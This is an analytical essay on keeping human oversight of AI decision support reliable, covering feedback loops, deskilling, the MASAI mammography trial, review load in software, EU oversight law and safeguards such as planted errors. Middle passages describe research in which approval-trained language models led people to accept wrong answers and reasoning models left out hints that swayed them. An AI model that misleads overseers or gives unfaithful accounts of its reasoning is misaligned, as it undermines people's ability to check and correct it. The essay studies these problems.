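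People may also be slow to change their view of a machine. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people learned after every task whether the AI had been right, and then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of cases, their estimate did not change. Biswas and colleagues warn that people may still have learned but rounded their answers or not bothered to report small changes. People changed their estimates more often when the outcome was further from what they had expected. An update to the AI that makes errors slightly more common in one group of patients would produce few such surprises, and clinicians would learn of many of them late or never.

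Explanations of individual answers don't show users everything an update has changed. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) uses the term "update opacity" for cases in which users cannot understand how or why an update changed a system. Suppose a doctor enters the same findings for two similar patients, one before an update and one after it, and gets two different diagnoses. She cannot assume that the newer one is correct, because retraining can make a system worse on some cases. Even if both diagnoses come with faithful explanations, she may still not know what else the new version does differently. If two hospitals retrain the same product on their own patients, a doctor who works at both may get different diagnoses for the same findings on the same day.

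Knowing a system's weaknesses may help only until the next update. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports that people worked better with AI on three kinds of task after learning how it performed on particular groups of cases. But such a description applies to only one version of the system. A radiologist who has learned to double-check the AI's readings of images from an old scanner may keep doing so after an update has fixed that weakness and created another.

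### A machine that learns from its own advice

Software that a hospital never updates avoids these problems but gradually gets worse as patients and equipment change. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports a five-year simulation in which the model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024 without retraining. With weekly retraining, it was still 0.838. Retraining may not always keep up with these changes, and Goldberg, Pinsky and Galitsky (2021), in *A bi-directional adversarial explainability for decision support*, point out that people may be losing the expertise to compensate at the same time.

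Retraining creates a different problem when the new data come from decisions that the machine has influenced. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give an illustrative case involving ECMO, a treatment that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body:

1. Developers train a model on records from 2015 to 2020. For a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, it predicts a 9% chance of survival.
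2. The hospital does not offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance is below 10%.
3. The patient therefore does not receive ECMO and dies, as the model predicted. The same happens to others like him.
4. The developers retrain the model on records from 2020 to 2025, in which survival in this group is even lower.
5. The new model predicts a 0% chance of survival, so the hospital continues to withhold ECMO.

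The new model describes its data correctly, but those data no longer show how such patients would do with ECMO. If the treatment improves, nobody will find out that it could now save these patients.

Faithful explanations would not expose this loop. An explanation might list the transplant as a reason for the prediction, and that would be true, because the transplant does lower the predicted chance of survival. The doctor's experience would support it too, since every such patient she has seen recently has died. To notice the loop, she would need to know that the hospital had withheld treatment from the patients in the training data, which an explanation of a single prediction doesn't normally include.

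*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of loop. The machine's advice can change what happens to patients, as in the ECMO case, or it can change which data developers have for training. If melanoma software marks a mole as harmless, for example, the doctor usually won't send it to a pathologist. A melanoma that both the software and the doctor miss may therefore stay in the records as harmless, and retraining would teach the software to repeat its mistake. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (2024) cites earlier work on a healthcare system whose predictions got worse over time because of its own past errors.

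A feedback loop can also make a useful model look bad. Suppose that, without early treatment, 60 out of 100 patients with certain signs would develop dangerously low blood pressure. The model warns their doctors, who treat them early, and only 20 develop it. A model retrained on these records without allowing for the treatment would put the risk at 20%. If doctors considered that too low to act on, they would stop treating such patients early, and 60 in 100 would again develop it. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls this "updating away useful signals".

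Checking a model's accuracy after deployment may not reveal the harm it causes. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they no longer get radiotherapy, although their tumours respond to it better. They now die sooner, while the other patients live as long as before. This widens the survival gap between the two groups, so the model appears better at telling them apart.

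They prove that this can happen in a simplified setting where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. They also show that if a model's predicted risks match the actual rates both before and after a hospital acts on them, the model has changed nothing and was useless for the decision. Some loss of accuracy may therefore mean that a model is helping.

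Much of this evidence consists of proofs and illustrations, so it does not show how often such loops harm patients. But the conditions for them exist in practice. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes a new version of a risk score used in Scotland. Its developers built the new version while family doctors could see the old one and act on it.

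### Explanations that win approval

Vendors may also retrain the part of a system that produces explanations. Suppose melanoma software has learned to rely partly on the rulers that doctors place next to suspicious moles. It produces two explanations for a correct diagnosis, one that mentions the ruler and one that mentions only an irregular border. Doctors cannot see which explanation is faithful to how the software reached the diagnosis, and they will rate the second one higher because it makes medical sense. If the vendor trains on those ratings, the software will learn to mention the border while the ruler continues to influence its diagnoses.

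In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), training on human approval did not make a language model better at its tasks, but it made people with limited time more likely to accept its wrong answers, by 24% on a reading task and 18% on a programming task. The experiment checked whether the answers were correct but not whether the explanations were faithful.

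Researchers can test faithfulness by changing something that influences an answer and checking whether the stated reasons mention it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at the cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Rewarding models for correct answers made their reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

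Newer models have replaced both models, so the percentages do not describe current systems. A hospital that changes models would have to test the explanations again. The test also covers only influences that the researchers planted. A model may leave a hint out of its explanation when it can use the hint without any reasoning, but still write down the steps it needs for a hard calculation.

### When person and machine make the same mistakes

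A second opinion is useful only if it is sometimes right when the first is wrong. In a hypothetical example, the machine errs in 5% of cases and the doctor in 10%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 5% × 10% = 0.5% of cases. If the doctor also catches a machine error whenever her own judgement is right, she catches 90% of the machine's errors.

If their errors are correlated, they coincide more often. With error rates *p* and *q* and a correlation of ρ, the share of cases in which both are wrong is

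pq + ρ√[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)]

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Machine errors she catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.25 | 2.1% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |

The doctor's own error rate is 10% in every row, so a test of her unaided skill would not detect the change. The clinic would have to give her and the machine the same cases separately and compare which ones they get wrong to detect it.

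Working with the machine may reduce a person's own errors and still make her worse at catching the machine's. If it reduces her error rate from 10% to 5% but raises the correlation between her errors and the machine's from 0 to 0.5, the share of machine errors she catches falls from 90% to just under half.

In the experiments in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) found that AI advice made individuals more accurate, but also made their answers more alike and reduced the knowledge they had that the AI lacked. In simulations based on their data, groups of people who had worked with AI were far less effective than groups who had not, because their members were worse at correcting one another's mistakes. In a clinic where everyone uses the same software, a second opinion from a colleague could likewise be less likely to catch a doctor's mistake.

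*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) examines how bias passes from people to an AI and back to people. In one experiment, people judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad on average, and chose "sad" slightly too often, about 53% of the time. An AI trained on their answers amplified this bias, choosing "sad" 65% of the time. New participants started without the bias, but when they worked with this AI, their share of "sad" answers rose from about 50% to 56%. The participants had no professional training in the task, so specialists might resist this influence better.

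Faithful explanations do not prevent convergence and could speed it up. For example, if software relies on a misleading feature and its explanation accurately identifies that feature, a dermatologist can learn to rely on it too.

### Whether adapting together helps

People and machines that adapt to each other can also become a better team. PEIRS improved because a pathologist corrected it, and Hatherley notes that after an update, teams regain their old performance once users learn how the new version behaves. A system that learns which mistakes a particular doctor often makes could advise her where she needs it most. Stopping all adaptation would give up these benefits.

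There is little evidence on how such adaptation turns out in the long run. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviews 50 works in this field. In 23 of them neither side adapted, in 8 only the AI adapted, in 12 only people adapted, and in 7 both did. Only 11 of the 50 observed people and AI for more than one episode, and changes such as deskilling or convergence can't show up within one episode. Moghaddam and Alipour chose the works to cover the range of mechanisms, not to count all the literature, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

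Researchers propose ways for a system to adapt but rarely specify how anyone should validate, deploy or withdraw its updates. Withdrawing an update is particularly difficult once people have adapted to it. A hospital can reinstall the old version in an afternoon, but its doctors will have learned where the new version fails and may have forgotten the old one's weaknesses. Patient records from the months when the new version was in use will also still reflect its advice, and the vendor may use those records to train the next version.

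## How the roles of person and machine change

A person's job can change gradually and without any record, whereas a software update happens on a known date. For example, a hospital that buys diagnostic software can have fewer people look at each scan without changing the radiologist's title or contract. Premise 6 is that, after such changes, someone still has the time, information and authority to act on a doubt.

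The roles of person and machine depend on who performs a task, who checks the result, who decides what to do and who answers for the outcome. A dermatologist without software does all of this herself. If software diagnoses a mole and she reviews the diagnosis, she still checks the result, decides what to do and answers for the outcome. If her clinic lets the software clear harmless-looking moles on its own, the software also decides in those cases, and nobody checks. Because a patient can't sue a program, someone at the clinic still has to answer for a missed melanoma.

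The explanation a person needs depends on her role. A doctor diagnosing one mole needs reasons about that mole. Someone supervising software that handles hundreds of moles a day needs to know in which situations it fails. An auditor needs records across many cases of what the software advised, what the doctor did and what the pathologist found. She could look at ten thousand images with the suspicious border marked and still not learn that the software misses pale melanomas.

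### Responsibility without control

The parts of a role can move separately, so a person may keep the responsibility after losing the means to exercise it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

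In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, a job that involved the kind of long, uneventful watch Bainbridge had warned about. US accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent complacency among its drivers. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

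Elish's older example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that managers had ignored a recurring blockage and cut corners on valve tests, and that the designers had left the operators without the information they needed.

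A heavy workload can have the same effect as a missing indicator. Suppose a hospital gives a radiologist 150 AI-written reports to approve in a six-hour session, and a proper check takes five minutes. She has time to check only 72, but she signs all 150. If she can't tell which reports are risky, she will catch at most about half of the machine's errors, however skilled she is and good its explanations are.

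In *Cooperation After the Algorithm*, Codreanu (2026) treats relying on AI as worthwhile only when the value of its information exceeds the cost of consulting it plus the expected loss that remains with people when it is wrong. The AI bears none of that loss, so Codreanu wants organisations to take on more of it instead of passing it to individual users. The framework is theoretical, and moving liability does not in itself make patients safer. A radiologist who bears none of the loss also has less reason to read explanations. It makes more sense to place the loss on whoever can reduce it. In the example of the 150 reports, that is the manager who sets the workload.

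### Breast screening: the machine decides who gets a second reader

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested a different division of the work. Software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the scores, and the software marked suspicious spots in examinations scored 8 or higher.

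Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to one of the two arrangements. The table combines the results on cancers found and workload from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the later results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

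| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women included | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The trial mainly tested whether the interval-cancer rate with AI would be at most 20% higher than with standard reading. It was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), and the whole interval is below the 20% limit. The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

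The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Many of the additional cancers would probably not have been found before the next screening. Some may be dangerous tumours that doctors can now treat early, and others might never have caused harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the trial's published analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

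This trial is the best evidence that people and AI can divide safety-critical work in a new way without losing reliability. Radiologists did 61,248 readings of 53,043 examinations, so at most about 15% of examinations had a second reading, and the software replaced the second reader for the rest. However, the software gave scores and marks but no reasons, so the trial provides little evidence about explanations. It also did not measure how well the radiologists read without AI after years of working with it.

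A radiologist reading a mammogram alone needs to know what the software marked as suspicious, while the head of the screening programme needs to know which cancers tend to get scores below 10, because only one person will read those mammograms. A software update can change how cancers are scored. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past examinations. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. The share of interval cancers given the top score hardly changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%.

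Under the MASAI rule, more than half of those interval cancers would therefore have gone to a single reader with either version. Some were probably not yet visible, so a second reader would not have found them all. To see the pattern, someone has to link the scores to cancers diagnosed up to two years later, because no explanation of a single score could reveal it.

### Software: from writing to reviewing

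Many programmers now direct an AI that writes code, and they and their colleagues review the result. A programmer submits each proposed change as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on and approve before it joins the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a company that sells customer-support software, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

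| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, but AI probably did not cause all of the increase. The researchers' main estimate of AI's effect, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is a rise to 1.46 times. The company's total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level because the number of active developers also rose. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

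Reviewers met the extra demand mostly by approving more changes without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three reviews a month both before and after, while silent approvals roughly doubled. The total number of pull requests about tripled, and the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so roughly nine times as many went unreviewed. Human review declined for other code as well as AI-written code. Changes that the company labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month.

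Quality showed no sharp drop. Programmers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were no more likely than others to lead to a quick bug fix rather than a new feature.

He and colleagues describe that link as coarse and warn that their measures miss incidents and long-term maintenance problems. The automated reviewers may have caught the problems that people no longer looked for, and someone who approved without comment may still have read carefully.

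Studies of open-source software suggest a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by people with AI closed without an explicit review.

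Most of this work is not safety-critical. A company can usually undo a faulty change to a customer-support website, unlike an unnecessary operation. But the limit on reviewing capacity applies to any job in which a machine produces more for people to check. The catch rate is the share of outputs that people examine multiplied by the share of errors they catch in those outputs. If reviewers still catch half of the errors in what they examine, but examine 68% of outputs instead of 89%, the catch rate falls from 44.5% to 34%.

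A reviewer who can't examine everything needs help choosing what to examine. She could choose better if she knew which parts of the product a change affects, which tests it has passed and where similar changes have failed before. A fluent page of reasons for every change would give her more to read without helping her choose.

### Power grids, railways and air traffic

Control rooms are changing in a similar way, but the evidence comes from plans and expert judgement, not trials. Mussi and colleagues worked with operators of power grids, railways and air traffic services to describe how AI could share their work.

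Air traffic supervisors divide the sky into sectors and decide when to split or merge them, currently without an integrated decision-support system. With a low level of automation, an AI would recommend a plan, and the supervisor could ask for reasons and adjust it. Under "management by consent", the AI would carry out the plan once the supervisor approved it. With full automation, the supervisor could only revise the plan afterwards.

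The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a comparable scale in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. At level 1, AI assists a person. At level 2, which EASA calls human-AI teaming, AI also makes decisions and acts while a person directs or supervises it. Level 3 is advanced automation with little or no human supervision.

Such levels describe who is supposed to decide, but not whether that person can. Some sector changes are planned one or two hours ahead, and others are made within minutes, for example when a controller falls ill. A supervisor who has an hour can compare the AI's plan with alternatives. If she has only two minutes, she may have little choice but to approve it, even though her formal role is the same.

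Grid engineers are in a better position to check an AI's proposals because they already look for remedies by hand and test them in simulations before they act. If an AI proposed the remedy, they could still run the simulation, which would test the proposal independently of the AI's reasons. In the most automated railway scheme, the AI reschedules trains and carries out its own decisions, while supervisors adjust settings such as which trains have priority. Reasons for rerouting one train would be of little use to these supervisors, who need to know when the system's overall performance is getting worse and which setting to change.

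Mussi and colleagues distinguish explanations, which give the reasons for a system's past actions, from transparency, which shows its current state. An operator who may have to intervene needs to know the current state but doesn't need to understand the algorithm. Technical staff need to know how the algorithm's configuration affects the network, and accident investigators need to reconstruct what happened.

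One proposal responds to Bainbridge's worry about passive supervisors by making the person a "director" who instructs several AI agents and stays actively involved. This would keep people busy, but directing agents is a different skill from rerouting power by hand, so it would not necessarily prepare them to take over.

### What EU law requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

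- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as safety components in electricity supply. The later date covers AI in products that already need safety approval, including many medical devices.

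Article 14 addresses much of premise 6, because it covers information and the power to overrule the machine. But it sets no limit on how many cases one person may oversee, so the radiologist with 150 reports could have every function the article lists and still not have enough time. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough either. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which wrong AI advice misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy. Mussi and colleagues consider it an open question how far people can oversee such systems.

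### Whether lost skills still matter

If machines become reliable enough, it may not matter that people can no longer do the work. Medicine has dropped skills before. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) describes how the surgeon Nabil Chehade once worried about how younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would deal with complications, because they did not know how to open the abdomen. About 15 to 20 years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without open surgery. The argument is serious, although this example is one surgeon's memory and not data on outcomes.

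The formula for the team's error rate shows why. Suppose a machine is wrong in 0.1% of cases and unavailable in 0.01%, and the person working with it catches none of its errors, never overrides it and gets half of all cases wrong when working alone. The team's error rate is then about 0.105%, compared with 1.36% for the skilled dermatologist and her weaker software in year 1 of the earlier example. A hospital that kept the old arrangement to preserve her skill would harm more patients.

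This advantage lasts only while the machine's error rate stays low, so somebody has to notice if a new scanner raises it. Outcome records can reveal such a rise without anyone re-reading the scans, but in breast screening some of the evidence takes two years to arrive. The records also depend on skilled people, such as the pathologists who examine the tissue. If they have learned to judge as the software does, their findings are a weaker check on it.

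Surgery also differs from AI advice because the new skill belongs to the surgeon. Keyhole surgeons replaced one human skill with another, which they practise every week. A doctor who leaves diagnosis to software may be unable to diagnose without it.

When people lose a skill, reliable cooperation depends on having a tested fallback that does not need that skill. A fallback is tested if people have used it under realistic conditions, with the machine off or wrong, and errors stayed within the limit. Someone or something must also be able to trigger it without the lost skill. The table shows what each fallback would require but not whether anyone has tested it.

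| Work | Fallback | Does it need the skill people may lose? |
|---|---|---|
| Rescheduling trains | Independent signals prevent collisions | No for safety, yes for restoring the timetable |
| Business software | Restore the previous version | No, once someone has noticed the fault |
| Keyhole surgery | Treat the complication without open surgery | No for many complications, perhaps yes for the rest |
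| Breast screening with AI | Two radiologists read every mammogram | Yes |
| Airliner on autopilot | Pilots fly by hand | Yes |

A railway dispatcher who has forgotten how to reschedule trains can cause long delays. But Mussi and colleagues explain that the signalling works independently of the rescheduling system and prevents its decisions from creating danger. In such a case, it is reasonable to let people lose the skill if the operator can accept the delays.

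Breast screening does not pass the test so easily. At the MASAI rates, returning to double reading would require about 79% more readings. A programme that had cut its staff to match the lower workload could not switch back quickly, even if all its radiologists had kept their skills. It could postpone appointments during a short outage, as a clinic whose endoscopists find fewer growths without AI could postpone colonoscopies. Postponement does not help when the software keeps running but gradually misses more cancers, because nobody knows there is a reason to stop.

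## Conditions under which cooperation stays reliable

A hospital can stop using software that has begun to miss more cancers only if someone notices the change. Several safeguards could reveal or prevent such a change, and each would make one of the weaker premises in the argument for explanations more likely to hold. The table lists the strongest kind of evidence for each safeguard. We found no field trial of any of them that followed professionals for years.

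| Safeguard | Premise it would support | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the advice | 1 and 2: people tell right advice from wrong, even under pressure | Laboratory experiments, with mixed results |
| Planted errors | 2 and 6: people keep checking, and have time to | Practice in airport screening |
| Scheduled unaided practice | 3: people keep their skill | Practice in aviation |
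| Rules for changing reliance | 4: people can still withdraw reliance | Mathematical model |
| Staged updates with a way back | 5: updates leave people's picture of the machine valid | Laboratory experiments, practice in software |
| Rehearsed fallback with a stopping limit | 4 and 6: someone can act on a doubt | Practice in other industries |

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people think before they accept an AI's advice, for example by withholding it until they have given their own answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to methods that medicine and aviation used to interrupt hasty judgement long before AI, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

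*To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an early test with 199 online participants. For each pictured meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly for 75% of the meals.

| | No AI | Advice with explanation | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
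| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but on the meals the AI got wrong, people without AI still identified the right ingredient almost twice as often as the forcing group. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing must have lowered accuracy on the meals the AI got right. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that forcing reduces reliance on correct advice.

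The averages imply that accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to about 67%. If so, forcing improves overall accuracy only when the machine is wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. This estimate is rough, because small errors in the averages would shift it a lot. But a clinic whose software is wrong in 1% of cases should probably expect forcing to make its ordinary results slightly worse while giving better protection when the software fails.

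Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They failed particularly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, 2022) reports that in radiology, people who recorded a provisional answer agreed less with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague.

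*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared consulting an AI before and after answering, in a randomised trial with 70 US doctors and written cases based on real patients. Doctors who consulted a customised GPT-4 from the start scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's opinion and revising their answers. The difference between the two groups' final scores was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 percentage points better (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

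Doctors who answered first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 in the other order, but this difference was also not significant. Among doctors who followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and significant. A radiologist with 80 scans to read would not have that kind of extra time for each one.

The transcripts also show that doctors in the answer-first group pasted their answers into the chat with the case. The AI seemed to lean towards those answers, although it was instructed to analyse the case independently first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) concerns the same risk. A hospital can avoid it by having the software finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's answer.

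Users' dislike of cognitive forcing may be a smaller obstacle than is often assumed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes a trade-off in which the most effective designs frustrate people most. In *To Trust or to Think*, participants rated forcing designs as more complex but were not significantly less willing to use them. Participants who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so satisfaction surveys are a poor guide to which design to buy.

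Recording first answers also lets the clinic track how well the dermatologist diagnoses without the software. If first answers become quicker and less accurate while final answers stay good, the safeguard is failing, because the dermatologist is typing in a placeholder to get to the software's diagnosis.

### How long a decline can stay hidden

The other safeguards depend on someone noticing a decline, which takes more cases than most managers would expect. Suppose a hospital compares a success rate p₁ in one period with a rate p₂ in a later one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, it needs roughly this many cases in each period:

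n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detecting a real difference. Budzyń and colleagues reported that adenoma detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. For a fall of that size, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.377 / 0.0036, or about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the change and 820 after it.

An endoscopist who performs 300 procedures a year would need almost three years to reach 820 unaided procedures if she did them all unaided, or 27 years if she did only one in ten that way.

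Pooling cases from several doctors helps, but each additional case from the same doctor adds less information, because patients of the same doctor have more similar results than patients of different doctors. With m cases per doctor and a correlation r between them, the required number of cases is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. If 20 doctors contribute 41 cases each and r is 0.02, the factor is 1.8. The hospital would then need about 1,480 cases, or 36 doctors. Comparing each doctor with her own earlier results removes part of this increase.

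### Planted errors

Airports face an extreme version of this problem, because a screener may spend a whole career without seeing a bomb. Airports use threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a fictional threat to the image of a passenger's bag (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). If the screener doesn't respond within a set time, a message says that they missed the threat. They also get a message when they find it or raise an alarm although the machine projected nothing.

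Projected threats make targets less rare and give screeners feedback they almost never get from real work. They can also show when a person can no longer keep up. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, cites a study of data from projected threats in which screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. A hospital could use planted errors to measure how many reports a radiologist can properly check in one session.

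In a dermatology clinic, the software would occasionally show a dermatologist an archived mole with a wrong diagnosis, record whether she overruled it, and tell her immediately afterwards that the diagnosis was wrong. No patient would be at risk, because a pathologist had already diagnosed the mole.

Planting errors makes the catch rate measurable. In the invented example of the dermatologist, the rate fell from 60% to 30% over five years. By the formula, about 40 planted errors in each period would be enough to detect that drop. At one error a week, each period would take about nine months. If the clinic relied on natural errors instead, and the software was wrong in 1% of cases, it would need about 4,000 cases to get 40 errors, and a confirmed diagnosis for each case.

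The planted errors have to resemble the machine's real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger point out in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some projected threats look artificial, which could undermine the method. A clinic could reuse errors its software actually made and replace them after each update. Some of the planted errors should be omissions, with the software's mark removed from a cancer, because experienced breast screening readers did much worse on cancers the software had missed. The collection would still lack errors that nobody has discovered.

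In medicine, the evidence that planted errors can measure how often clinicians catch AI mistakes comes from simulations, such as the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a physical simulation in which clinicians received safe and unsafe AI recommendations. In one condition, an actor playing the bedside nurse followed a script to challenge their decisions. No long-term trial was found that tests whether planting errors in routine clinical work keeps the catch rate from falling.

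The method may be failing if staff catch nearly all the planted errors but outcome records show that they still miss real ones, which suggests that they have learned to recognise the planted ones. It may also be failing if staff start to overrule correct advice more often because they know some of it is deliberately false.

### Unaided practice and how fast skills fade

An industry can require practice, as aviation does. Besides following the rule on recent take-offs and landings, US airlines have since 2019 had to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings and to recover from a full stall. The crew of flight 447 faced both problems at once. These rules don't establish how much skill a given amount of practice preserves.

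When people train in a simulator to work without automation, the simulator has to leave it out too. Cognitive World's *Deskilling Healthcare* (2025) suggests that doctors regularly train to make decisions without AI, but notes that pilots' simulators often include the same automated systems as their aircraft.

How often people need practice depends on how fast they forget. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined studies of people who had stopped practising a task. After more than a year without practice, performance had dropped by 1.4 standard deviations on average, so a typical person did worse than about 92% of people had done before the break. Skill at thinking tasks faded more than skill at physical ones, which fits what Casner and colleagues found in airline pilots.

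Resuscitation is a partial exception. A review by Yang, Yen and colleagues (2012) found that health workers' knowledge and skills in advanced life support both declined within six months to a year of training, with practical skills fading faster. People probably forget a task learned on a course sooner than a dermatologist forgets work she has done for 20 years. These rates therefore suggest practising rarely used skills every few months, but they can't be used to schedule practice in reading scans.

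The Polish study gives a reason to doubt that practising on unaided cases is enough. After the centres introduced AI, their doctors still did 47% of examinations without it, far more practice than any hospital would schedule, but their unaided detection fell. If AI caused the fall, it probably depended on how attentively the doctors worked in those examinations, so practice may need a score and feedback to be useful.

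Test sets can provide both. Readers in Britain's breast screening programme already assess sets of difficult mammograms with known answers in a scheme called PERFORMS. Such sets also need far fewer cases, because every case can contain something to find. About 80 cases per test are enough to detect a fall from 80% to 60% in the share of hard cases a reader gets right.

A practice schedule is too sparse if people do noticeably worse on the first cases of each session than on the last. They are relearning the skill each time, so they would perform at their worst when an outage began. I found no long-term trial comparing practice schedules for people who work with AI.

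### Present patients and future skill

Unaided practice on real patients raises an ethical problem, because the patients treated during practice go without the machine's help, while the benefit goes to someone who needs the doctor's skill when the machine fails years later.

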